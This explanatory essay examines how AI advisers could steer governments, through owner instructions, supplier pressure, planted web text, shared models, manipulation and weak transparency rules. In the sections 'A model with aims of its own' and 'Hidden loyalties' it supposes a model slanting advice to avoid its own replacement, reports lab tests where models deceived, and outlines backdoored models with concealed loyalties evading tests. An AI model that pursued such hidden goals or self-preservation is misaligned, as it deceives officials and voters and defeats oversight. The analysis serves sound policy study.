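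The government that receives the advice also decides whether it is neutral. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", and Brookings, an American think tank, asks what being free of it would mean in practice. A supplier that is unsure has a commercial reason to give answers the administration will like, and the same system may then advise career officials who are supposed to tell ministers what they do not want to hear. Suppliers also know that a dispute with the government can harm their business. Dunn reports that the administration declared Anthropic, which had resisted its demands, a "supply chain risk", a label it normally applies to Chinese companies.

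The order covers only federal purchases, and its text in the Federal Register states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. However, a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the version that satisfies its largest customer. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that OMB also advised agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers set during training. This protects trade secrets but leaves agencies to judge a model mainly by its answers and by what the supplier tells them.

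OMB also allows developers to build in partisan judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* warns that this could encourage companies to infer users' politics from their history and quietly adjust the answers. The essay's author, who discloses consulting income from Meta and from a cryptocurrency investor, wants users to choose a slant openly instead. If the exception is read loosely, a model could give two officials opposite advice and still count as neutral.

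### Outsiders who write for machines

Outsiders cannot change a model's instructions, but they can add to the text it is trained on or finds in a search. Dunn describes how somebody could set up thousands of websites, not meant for human visitors, to spread claims to models this way. The tactic is cheap, and because AI companies do not disclose their training data, outsiders can hardly tell whether it has worked.

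In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in five languages. According to Dunn, nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources attributed to Russian intelligence. This shows that the material reaches chatbots, but a chatbot may cite a Kremlin site to report what the Kremlin claims without endorsing it. The finding also doesn't show that anyone planted the pages for chatbots to find, because Russian state media publish in many languages for human readers, and a search for news of the war will turn up their pages.

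Planted text is likely to work best on obscure technical questions, where little else has been written and ministers know least. There are thousands of independent reports on Ukraine, but there may be only a dozen pages on the rules for importing a particular pesticide, and a manufacturer could write half of them. Volume alone may not be enough, though, since access to posts on X hardly changed Grok's advice in Miyazaki and Hall's study.

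AI-written text can also pass from one company's model to another's. Koch and Posztos report that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. A minister who avoids Grok because of its owner may still get an answer based on an article that xAI's model wrote.

### A model with aims of its own

The fourth possibility is that the model steers the government without anyone directing it to. Training might leave a model with a goal that its maker did not intend, such as keeping itself in use, and the model might give misleading advice when that served the goal. This could happen in ordinary work. For example, an adviser drafting the options for replacing an old computer system that it is part of could make its own replacement look expensive.

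Nobody has documented an AI model steering a government in pursuit of its own goals. However, AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have reported tests in which their models deceived people or concealed what they were doing. These tests show that the models can deceive people, but they are weak evidence about how models would advise ministers. The testers usually built situations in which deception would be useful, and a model that misleads someone to finish a task need not have any lasting goal.

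A model that planned to steer a government would also face practical obstacles. Each conversation with a chatbot typically starts afresh, so a plan that needed months of consistent slanting would have to persist in the trained model itself or in stored files. The model would also have to identify which answers mattered. But a fixed preference can have a cumulative effect without a plan or any coordination between conversations, for example if a model slightly overstates the benefits of AI in every procurement paper.

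### One adviser for a whole parliament

Whoever controls an AI adviser shared by members of a parliament can reach all of them with one change to it. A lobbyist has to persuade them separately, and a rival can visit the same members to argue against him.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why that matters. Suppose 101 legislators vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, their errors tend to cancel out, and the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow one adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when some follow the adviser and the rest judge for themselves.

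| Legislators who follow the adviser | Majority is right | Majority is right when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | – |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |
| 20 | 73% | 34% |
| 30 | 61% | 3% |
| 101 | 60% | 0% |

Thirty followers do almost as much damage as 101. When the adviser is wrong, the 30 followers supply 30 of the 51 votes needed for the wrong answer, and about 28 of the other 71 members vote for it anyway. The last column applies to deliberate steering, because somebody who controls the adviser can choose when it is wrong. With 20 followers out of 101, that person would get the wrong result about two times in three.

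A better adviser does not remove the problem. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, each legislator improves her own judgement by following it, but if they all follow it, the majority's accuracy falls from 98 per cent to 90.

Real legislators are far from independent, because they follow party lines and read the same newspapers, so the 98 per cent figure exaggerates what a parliament has to lose. The calculation also does not apply to questions of pure value. It does show that consulting several models helps only if their errors differ. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested had the same political lean, and Grok without its special instructions resembled ChatGPT and Gemini. However, models that share a lean may not make the same factual mistakes, and Grok's changes of July 2025 show that an owner can make one model differ from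 the rest.

Checks inside government also weaken when people rely on the same model. Dunn describes officials, advisers and MPs who all use similar software to condense emails, write replies and summarise research. Suppose a slanted claim passes through three people, each of whom has an even chance of spotting it. One such claim in eight would get past all three if they read it independently, but one in two would if they all relied on the same model's summary and missed the same things.

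### Suppliers a government cannot easily leave

A government can punish a bad AI supplier by switching to another, but Dunn argues that Britain has given up much of this power. It let Google buy the London company DeepMind for £400 million in 2014 and now has no leading model of its own, whereas France has Mistral. A Downing Street spokesperson told Dunn that the development of AI was "not really in our hands" and that Britain needed a stronger partnership with the United States.

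A supplier has influence over a government that depends on its AI adviser, even if the supplier never alters the advice. Once a department has rebuilt its work around one system and let its drafting staff go, the supplier can raise the price or threaten to withdraw, and ministers may hesitate to regulate a company they cannot replace. A state-owned model would reduce that risk, but the government of the day would then control an adviser that the opposition might also use.

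### Hidden loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues warn of an extreme form of deliberate steering, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The group could do this in part by giving AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they secretly serve one person or faction while appearing to serve their users.

In this scenario, a chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign agent inside an AI company train a model to favour their side and hide that it does so. The model behaves normally in tests, so the government adopts it for briefings, legal advice and eventually security work. The company then uses the model to help build and check its successors, which inherit its loyalty, and fewer people examine the work. In a political crisis, AI systems across the government could delay a warning, advise that an unlawful order is lawful, or carry it out.

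The evidence supports only parts of this. A lone employee changed Grok's instructions, and Grok 4 searched for its owner's opinions, but people noticed both. The later steps require the model to have a loyalty that survives retraining, evades the company's security and shows no early signs. If each of five steps had a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it would succeed about a third of the time. Nobody can yet estimate the chances for each step well enough to choose between these figures.

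A coup would require AI systems that can act as well as advise, but someone with a smaller aim might need only the advice. For example, a model might slant one briefing in a thousand, always on contracts for a particular firm. Inspectors who checked 300 briefings at random would have about a one-in-four chance of drawing a slanted one, and they would still have to recognise it. They would be much more likely to catch it if they concentrated on subjects where somebody has a motive to slant the advice.

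### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no plot. States serve their people partly because elections force them to, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. The paper compares a state run largely by AI to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less.

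They expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper, faster and more obedient than officials, and because rival states are adopting it. In their scenario, politicians then ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Legislation becomes harder for people to follow, so the bodies that oversee AI need AI to help them. If machines produce most of the wealth, governments lose less by ignoring the public, and if machines also keep order, protests put less pressure on them. Elections continue, but voters and even politicians have little influence over the main decisions.

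The parts of society can check one another, as when a state regulates companies. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence can also do harm, as when tobacco companies lobbied governments, and that fixing a problem in one part of society can create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, the income protects people from poverty but makes them depend on the state, which no longer depends on them for revenue.

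In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts that gradual scenarios improve on stories of sudden takeover but thinks this one leaves out conflict. In it, he says, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, which could slow the process, reverse it or send countries in different directions. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

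Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. But his historical examples are analogies, and in most of them governments still needed workers and soldiers. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Strikes and elections will have their usual force if people object while the state still depends on them, but resistance may come too late if they wait until it no longer does. Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting either, since he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause the greatest disruption.

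### Rivals, opponents and older monopolies

Several institutions could interrupt steering well before it became that extreme. Using rival suppliers is probably the simplest defence against an owner, since xAI could not change ChatGPT's advice to the same minister. It is less useful against a state that regulates several companies, or against planted pages that all their models draw on.

Opposition parties have a strong motive to find errors in a government's case, but they need their own knowledge to find them. A technology lobbyist told Dunn that, at a guess, about 30 British parliamentarians really understood AI. An opposition that uses the government's AI adviser for research may also miss the same errors as the adviser.

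Courts can demand reasons, as American judges do when someone challenges a federal regulation. But they judge whether the government acted lawfully, so a foolish policy based on slanted advice would normally survive if it was legal. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users have done better so far, exposing most of what is known about Grok, because anyone can question it. They would have much more trouble investigating a private system inside a ministry.

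AI might also reduce steering in government, because it could break the officials' "monopoly on advice" that Dunn's former civil servant remembered. Suppose a minister's officials mislead her on one question in ten, and an AI adviser also misleads her on one in ten, independently of the officials. They will both mislead her on only about one question in a hundred. On about another 18, only one of them will, and their disagreement may prompt her to investigate. This works only while the two sources remain separate. If her officials write their briefings with the same model, both may mislead her on as many as ten questions in a hundred, with no disagreement to warn her.

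## Where does advice end and steering begin?

Neutrality cannot be the test of legitimate advice, because no briefing is neutral. Someone who writes a page on flood defences leaves out most of what they read and has to put one option first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call people who arrange the setting in which others decide "choice architects". *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) applies the term to democratic debate. A surgeon is a choice architect when she describes an operation. She can say that 90 per cent of patients survive or that 10 per cent die, and if she gives both figures, she still has to put one first.

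An adviser has to present the options in some order, but this does not entitle him to choose the order most likely to get his favourite adopted. Some defenders of "nudges" argue that deliberately choosing one wording for a patient is not manipulation, since some wording is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a counterexample. Passengers on a packed underground train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man on his way to a job interview who uses the crush to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

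### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, while coercion removes their acceptable options. A manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and can do so without giving them a false belief. One of the paper's examples is Uber's app, which told drivers trying to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. The figure could be accurate, but the target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's habit of chasing goals.

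This account explains why manipulation is hard to resist, since a minister cannot weigh an influence she has not noticed. The account is also close to the working definition of steering.

However, some manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone while the parents know exactly what is going on. A chatbot that ended every answer by asking whether the minister had reconsidered the sea wall would be doing much the same. Plenty of hidden influence, on the other hand, is harmless. For example, a minister may not notice that a clear layout helped her understand a table.

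### Corrupted reasoning

Other philosophers look at how the influence affects a person's reasoning. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether. Taken literally, this covers little beyond the popular idea of hypnosis and subliminal advertising. A looser reading covers every appeal to feeling, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. But a minister who walks down a flooded street before she decides will probably decide better because of what she feels there.

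Robert Noggle offered a more precise version in 1996, defining manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of an ideal. A belief may be false, an emotion may not suit the situation, and a person may attend too much to something that matters little. His point about attention is especially useful for briefings, because a page of true statements can still direct a minister to the wrong thing. For example, a five-line summary of the flood plan could be entirely accurate but give three lines to a café that would lose its sea view and half a line to 400 homes at risk.

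In 2025 Noggle extended the idea into his Mistake Account, which treats all manipulation as a way of inducing mistakes. The account also covers pressure, since parents who give in to nagging make the mistake of acting against their better judgement.

One difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and in politics people often disagree about this. The member of parliament for the café's village, for example, may think its view deserves three lines. Honest errors are another difficulty. An engineer who sincerely reports the wrong cost gives the minister a false belief, but he has not manipulated her. Noggle's definition excludes this case because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, therefore classifies it as influencer-centered.

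### The adviser's intention

Intention distinguishes the engineer from a lobbyist who gives the same wrong figure on purpose. The difference affects whom the minister should blame and whose figures she should trust next time. But people can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan would sincerely deny intending this. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires no more intent than wanting somebody to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it.

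The requirement of intention is hard to apply to software. A program that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps whichever wins a candidate the most votes could settle on tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would drop the requirement, and others would deny that software can manipulate in the full sense. A third option is to hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent such tricks. Michael Klenk proposes that a manipulator is someone who disregards whether his method shows the other person any reasons to do what he wants.

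Klenk's proposal suits chatbots best, because training can make a model sycophantic by rewarding answers that users like, whether or not those answers give them good reasons. But the classification makes little difference for the minister. If the summary gives the café too much space, it distorts her decision just as much whether a model copied that emphasis from local newspapers or a lobbyist planned it.

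### The power to contest

Another possible criterion is whether the decision-maker can contest the advice, regardless of the adviser's state of mind. She can contest it if she can see its grounds, question them, get a second answer and reject the advice without unacceptable consequences. This criterion applies to both people and software, and it allows openly one-sided advice, such as a barrister's.

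The power to contest advice has exceptions as a criterion too. An adviser who knowingly gives a minister a false figure is deceiving her even if she could look it up in a minute. And a minister who relies on a climate model she cannot contest herself is not being steered if rival groups of scientists have examined it. The criterion must therefore include what others can do on her behalf. With that change, it is the most practical of the criteria for AI advice, because an office can check whether a briefing has sources and whether anyone has time to read them, while nobody can determine what a chatbot intended.

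### Who sets the aims?

These accounts mostly concern one person influencing another. A minister also acts for voters, which affects the case for steering her towards a good policy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Even if both are correct, voters have such a right, because they elected the minister to decide, and neither the adviser nor its owner stood for election. Susser and colleagues likewise want stronger protection for political decisions than for shopping.

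Yet no minister could govern without experts. Thomas Christiano's solution is a division of labour. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) argues that citizens stay "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims, including the trade-offs between conflicting values, and everyone else faithfully pursues them. He gives citizens this role because modern societies have no publicly accepted standard of moral expertise. An engineer can show that she understands sea walls, but nobody can show in the same way that he knows how much a farm should count against a street of houses.

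Choosing aims and choosing means overlap in practice. An AI adviser that recommends a flood wall four metres high is recommending a means, but the height depends on how often the town can be allowed to flood, which is a question of aims. Ivanković adds that experts' framing can influence which aims people express, so choosing the aims does not by itself put citizens in control. Christiano accepts that framing can threaten democratic decision-making at its heart, and he looks to open argument between opponents to reduce the danger.

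He used to think it was enough for experts to actually pursue the citizens' aims. A critic, Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that experts are doing this, and a way to respond when they lose that confidence. An AI adviser that served voters perfectly, but in a way nobody could verify, would therefore fall short.

### Widening and narrowing the options

Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, classifies experts by how they affect the list of choices. An "issue advocate" narrows the list, often to one option, while an "honest broker" clarifies or expands it. Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for an outcome while claiming only to report the science. On this view, an adviser may narrow the options as long as he admits it.

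Pielke's example of an honest broker is a travel website, which tells people what they could do rather than what they should do, but also decides which flight to show first. Listing more options doesn't guarantee neutrality either, since agenda theory shows that an added option can eliminate a rival and make a third option win. Pielke's reason for widening the list is a better guide to where advice ends. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, he says the decision-maker should be able to reduce the choice "based on his or her own preferences and values".

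He doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He recommends committees instead. A model is still a single adviser, not a committee, even if it lists ten options or is asked to write as five different experts.

### Rule by systems that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher is concerned with the citizens whom a decision binds. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within that system. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both.

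Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each item wherever a shelf has room. Very different products end up side by side, so workers need the algorithm's directions to find anything. They know its purpose is efficiency, but they cannot follow how it works. Danaher thinks this level of understanding is too low for decisions that coerce people. In his view, citizens do not need to grasp every detail, but they must be able to examine the factors that produced the result.

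He sees a trade-off and does not conclude that governments should do without algorithms, which can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and may be less prejudiced than officials. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the argument itself, claiming that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public.

Danaher was writing mainly about systems that search large sets of data for patterns. His argument applies only partly to chatbots, because an obscure system can help write a law that is not itself obscure. Citizens can examine the minister's reasons for each clause, wherever she got them, unless the only reason she can give is that the system recommended it.

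### Three tests for a piece of advice

AlgorithmWatch has a test for which uses of AI need safeguards, but a legislator's office must also judge each piece of advice it receives. Three questions would help it do this without knowing the adviser's motives.

One test for steering is whether the decision would change if only the order or wording of the briefing changed. A minister who has read one version cannot judge a second as if she had never seen the first, so her office would have to give different versions to similar readers. With about 25 readers for each version, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the 39 points that the disease problem produced among politicians. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,600 readers for each version, so the test can rule out only large effects. Even a changed answer may be harmless, because a minister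 who finds two options equally good may switch for any reason and lose nothing by it.

One test is whether the legislator can defend the decision without the adviser's text. She should be able to tell a colleague what the decision is for, what it costs, which alternative came closest and what would change her mind. She need not redo the calculations, but she should know whose they are and who has checked them. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a practised politician can find good reasons for almost anything after the event.

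*Could an opponent find what was left out?* To test this, the office gives the briefing and its sources to somebody who wants the opposite result. He could not find an omission if the sources are secret or the search would take longer than the time before the vote. If he searches and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the briefing is complete if he uses the same model or would also want such a fact left out.

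### Five kinds of advice

How much each test matters depends on the kind of advice. Suppose an AI adviser is helping the minister decide whether to protect a coastal town by building a sea wall or by paying residents to move.

A minister asks an AI adviser for a one-page summary of 300 letters from residents. The adviser's role here resembles Pielke's science arbiter, who answers factual questions and, in the words of naturalsciences.ch's *Model 7*, "does not tell the decision-maker what he or she ought to prefer". The main danger is omission. If the summary leaves out tenants, who would lose their homes without compensation, rewording it will not correct that, and the minister may defend her decision well without ever having heard of them. The opponent test matters most here, and it works only if somebody outside her office can read the letters.

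**A ranked list.** The adviser scores each plan from 0 to 10 for protection and for low cost, then combines the scores.

| Plan | Protection | Low cost | Total, equal weights | Total, protection counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Paying residents to move | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Raising the weight of protection from 50 to 60 per cent reverses the ranking. The scores may be a matter for experts, but the weights are a trade-off between values, which Christiano's scheme leaves to voters and the people they elect. If the list shows only the ranking, that trade-off has already been made for the minister. She could make it herself if she could see and change the weights. The swap test is useful here too, because readers who pick whichever option comes first in a shuffled list are following its position.

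**One recommendation.** The adviser writes, "Build the wall." This leaves the minister only one option, but it may be the least deceptive of the five items because she can see that the adviser is advocating something. Open advocacy becomes steering if the adviser presents its choice as a scientific finding or hides the assumption that decided it. The defence test suits this case. The minister has handed over the decision if her only argument for the wall is that the system recommended it.

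The swap test needs care with a draft bill, since changing the words may change the law. The risk lies in details that look technical. If clause 14 defines a "resident" as someone who owns a home, tenants get nothing, and a minister who meant to help everybody may sign it. She should be able to say what each important definition does and why she wants it, though many ministers would fail that test even on bills drafted by people. Unlike private advice, a published bill can be read in full by opponents, but they may still not learn which other definition the model could have offered.

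Suppose an AI adviser tailors its case for a flood wall to a particular minister. Some tailoring, such as using figures from her own constituency, only makes the argument relevant. It becomes manipulation when it works on a weakness, such as her guilt over a flood two years ago. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) includes this in its definition of manipulation, which involves targeting and exploiting a person's "decision-making vulnerabilities".

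The political theorist Keith Dowding would set a stricter standard and let persuaders use only reasons they accept themselves. That seems too strict for a coalition, where a secular minister may honestly show a religious colleague why the colleague's faith supports the bill. It is also no help in judging a model, which may not accept any reasons at all. A version of the swap test is easier to apply. The office compares the argument the minister received with the one written for a colleague of the opposite party. Different emphasis is normal, but if the two texts contradict each other about what the evidence supports, as AlgorithmWatch's replies to two German politicians did, at least one of them has been slanted to suit its reader.

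### Human advisers do the same

Officials, lobbyists and party aides also leave things out, rank options by hidden weights and flatter ministers, so anyone who worries about AI advice must explain why it deserves more suspicion than theirs. In some respects it doesn't, because the three tests also apply to people, and a ministry's briefing could easily fail all of them.

The answer also depends on the conditions that make it reasonable to rely on human experts. Christiano names four: solidarity, overlapping knowledge, competition and sanctions. They let citizens get warnings with little effort. A voter can learn that a party's flood policy rests on bad hydrology without understanding hydrology, because other experts have reasons to point it out.

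Sanctions depend on accountability, and a minister cannot dismiss a model as she can an official. Its supplier may lose a contract, but only if somebody traces a bad decision back to one answer among thousands. But an office can test a model in ways that an official would notice and not tolerate. It can submit the same request 100 times, reversing the options or removing any mention of the minister's party, and compare the replies. Such tests could make up for much of the missing accountability, provided the office runs them and the supplier does not change the model afterwards.

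Solidarity requires knowing an adviser's loyalties. The minister knows that her party aide shares her aims and that the builders' lobbyist wants the wall, so she reads the same sentence differently depending on which of them wrote it. She cannot make that adjustment for a model whose lean changes with the person asking. People also hide their loyalties, and a think tank may not name its donors, but those are facts about somebody that a journalist can uncover.

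Overlapping knowledge and competition both weaken when advisers become uniform. Christiano describes a chain in which an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to the public. Each of them understands enough to question the one before. That check weakens if they all ask the same model what the last person meant. Human experts can also think alike, especially if they trained in the same few departments. But a mistake by one ministry's officials does not normally reach the opposition's researchers and the newspapers at the same time, as a mistake by a shared model could.

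## What can transparency about the advisory system achieve?

A minister can contest an AI adviser's answer only if she knows that an AI was involved and something about how it works. Voters, journalists and rival parties need the same information to question her. A government or supplier could disclose any of four things, each of which helps different people.

| Disclosure | Who could use it | What it can reveal about steering |
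|---|---|---|
| That someone used AI | Voters, other legislators | Where an error or slant might be, but not its direction |
| The requests and the answers | Journalists, opposition researchers, auditors | Loaded questions, missing options and unsupported claims in one piece of advice |
| The system's instructions and sources | Programmers, outside experts, purchasing staff | An owner's orders and gaps in the material, but not a lean from training |
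| Results of political tests | Purchasing staff, parliamentary libraries | A lean that appears only across many answers |

### A label on the text

Since 2024, European Parliament staff have had to disclose when they use AI for their work, but members don't have to do so for speeches or amendments, according to TechCentral.ie. Binding rules for members might require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, and its constitutional affairs committee would have to consider that change.

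In November 2026 the European Parliament's administration was preparing new guidelines on AI use. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, summarised them in three points, quoted by the Italian news agency AGI in *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026): users should say when they have used AI, put nothing sensitive into a public tool, and check everything before passing it on. Officials had noticed a surge in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that do not exist. In another case, the Parliament's lawyers spent two days proving that ChatGPT had given a member wrong legal advice.

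A label would help those lawyers because it tells them which citations to check first. It is much less useful against steering. If a member asks a chatbot for ideas and then writes the amendment herself, she may not think there is anything to label, even though the chatbot has the most control over her options when she is asking for ideas. Labels also become less informative as AI use spreads. If nine in ten amendments carry one, a busy reader can't use it to decide which to check.

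Politicians who disclose that they use AI may also be criticised for it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told local media that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on running the country, which caused a backlash (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). The backlash gave politicians who saw it a reason to keep quiet about their own use. A parliament could look for unlabelled AI text with a classifier like the one researchers ran on Swedish motions, but the classifier would miss ideas that members took from AI and put in their own words.

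Software can label text too. British civil servants use a tool called Parlex to search and summarise parliamentary records. It puts a pink outline around anything the AI wrote and links to the original speeches, according to *Parlex*, an official description by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The links are more useful than the outline because an aide can follow them to check a quotation. But ministers' private offices use Parlex to prepare briefings, and the outline and links can both disappear when an aide copies a paragraph into a document. The minister would then read the summary without knowing that a model wrote it.

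### Asking for the prompts

Freedom of information law can give outsiders the questions put to an AI adviser and its answers, but a department can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. DSIT refused in its *Response* (2025). Kyle had used the same account for personal and official questions, and only the official ones counted as information that the department held. DSIT estimated that extracting them would take more than 24 hours of work, which would put the cost above the legal limit of £600.

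The department also suggested a narrower request, for a plain text copy of Kyle's official prompts and the replies. The magazine made that request the same day, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records the release a month later. The release contained seven questions. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that, besides asking about small businesses, Kyle had asked which podcasts would reach a wide audience and what words such as "antimatter" meant. The department had decided which of his questions were official, so readers could not check whether any of those it treated as private involved policy work.

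A data expert told New Scientist that the release might set a "precedent", but DSIT soon refused similar requests. Three days after the release, it received a request for the official prompts of four other ministers. In its April 2025 reply, also titled *Response* (2025), DSIT confirmed that it held the records but refused the request as "vexatious". Under this law, a request made in good faith can still be vexatious solely because answering it would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on staff, and DSIT said that material it might have to withhold was scattered through a large volume of data. That spring it also refused a request for all ministers' chatbot records, in another *Response* (2025), because even finding out whether it held them would cost too much. In *FOI2025-00257* (2025), DSIT refused a request for its own employees' chats.

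Some of this burden comes from poor record-keeping. If ministers kept official questions in a separate account, nobody would have to sort them from private ones. But Redbox, the government's own chatbot, stored data for 30 days and, according to DSIT's *Redbox*, not even administrators could read it. Government departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of users' prompts, which surprised a data protection specialist quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). The public could therefore learn less from a tool built for government work than from a minister's ChatGPT account.

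The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, has since issued guidance clarifying that the law covers anything staff generate with AI for work, including their prompts (Markson, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, May 2026). According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a public body must search any tool that keeps past conversations, and should move official information from it into its own records. But a search cannot recover a chat that a tool has already deleted. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the ICO accepted that the Home Office probably held no information in response to a request about its use of ChatGPT. An absence of records could mean either that nobody used the chatbot or that nobody kept the chats.

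An official denial can be just as hard to interpret. Germany's digital ministry denied that Karsten Wildberger had used chatbots as minister, although he had described spending hours with them. The research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery did not reply by the deadline.

If outsiders can obtain only official chats, a minister with an awkward question has a reason to ask it on her own phone. A disclosure rule could then reduce what the public sees and move sensitive questions to a less secure system. Requests work better if legal coverage depends on the subject of a chat rather than who owns the account. British law already does this in principle, since DSIT accepted that information held by a minister on the department's behalf can fall under the act.

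Some secrecy is justified, because a minister may need to ask what closing a hospital would save long before she has decided anything, and fear of a headline could stop her asking. British law lets departments withhold material about policy in development, and advice whose release would make officials less frank, if the public interest favours secrecy. The case for secrecy is stronger for the minister's questions than for the chatbot's answers, because a model has no career that frank advice could damage. Releasing chats after a decision, or showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, would protect the minister while she is deciding and still let others check the chatbot's answers for omissions.

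A single chat can reveal a loaded question or a missing option, but it seldom reveals a political tilt. In AlgorithmWatch's test with two German politicians, each reply on AI regulation would have looked reasonable on its own. If the evidence on a question is evenly balanced but a model supports stronger regulation in 60 per cent of its answers instead of 50, an auditor would need about 200 comparable answers for a four-in-five chance of detecting the tilt.

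AlgorithmWatch points out that checks on individual users cannot detect when many officials receive similar, skewed answers. Detecting this requires comparing chats across a department, but DSIT cited the volume of material as one reason for refusing to release the records of just four ministers. Automatic comparison inside government would take less work than public release because staff would not have to remove confidential passages first, but the public would have to rely on whoever made the comparison.

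### What a public register reveals

The United Kingdom also publishes information about AI tools without waiting for a request. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe a tool's purpose, model, data and risks in a public register. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

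Whether the register must include advisers to ministers depends on how one reads its scope. The Government Digital Service says the duty covers tools that deal directly with the public or have a significant influence on decisions "with public effect". A UK government press release refers to "decisions made about people". A system that scores benefit claims fits both descriptions, while a chatbot that helps a minister redesign the benefit fits the first but perhaps not the second. The European Parliament took a broad view in November 2026, voting 405 to 133 for a resolution proposing a right to "algorithmic transparency". The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* explains this as clearer information about how automated systems "make or influence decisions".

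The British duty to publish records of tools is government policy, not law. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister said that a team asking for money for a tool within the register's scope must first commit to publishing a record. He also said that no single reporting system counts all the AI tools in use. Spending controls help enforce the rule, but a minister or official could use a free chatbot without triggering them.

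Redbox and Parlex both have records. DSIT lists the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Redbox users could choose from and says that it put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around them, so outsiders can infer that it added few instructions of its own. DSIT also says that its purpose was to provide access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". Each reply carried a reminder that models make mistakes, and users could rate the reply from one to five stars. Developers reviewed the ratings every month, but users may give a flattering answer five stars, so this check could miss sycophancy or even reward it.

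The Redbox record also shows the limits of relying on a department to describe its own system. DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, although the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AlgorithmWatch adds that Accenture, a consulting firm, helped develop the tool. DSIT may have read the question more narrowly, but a reader who saw only that answer would not learn whose choices could affect the advice.

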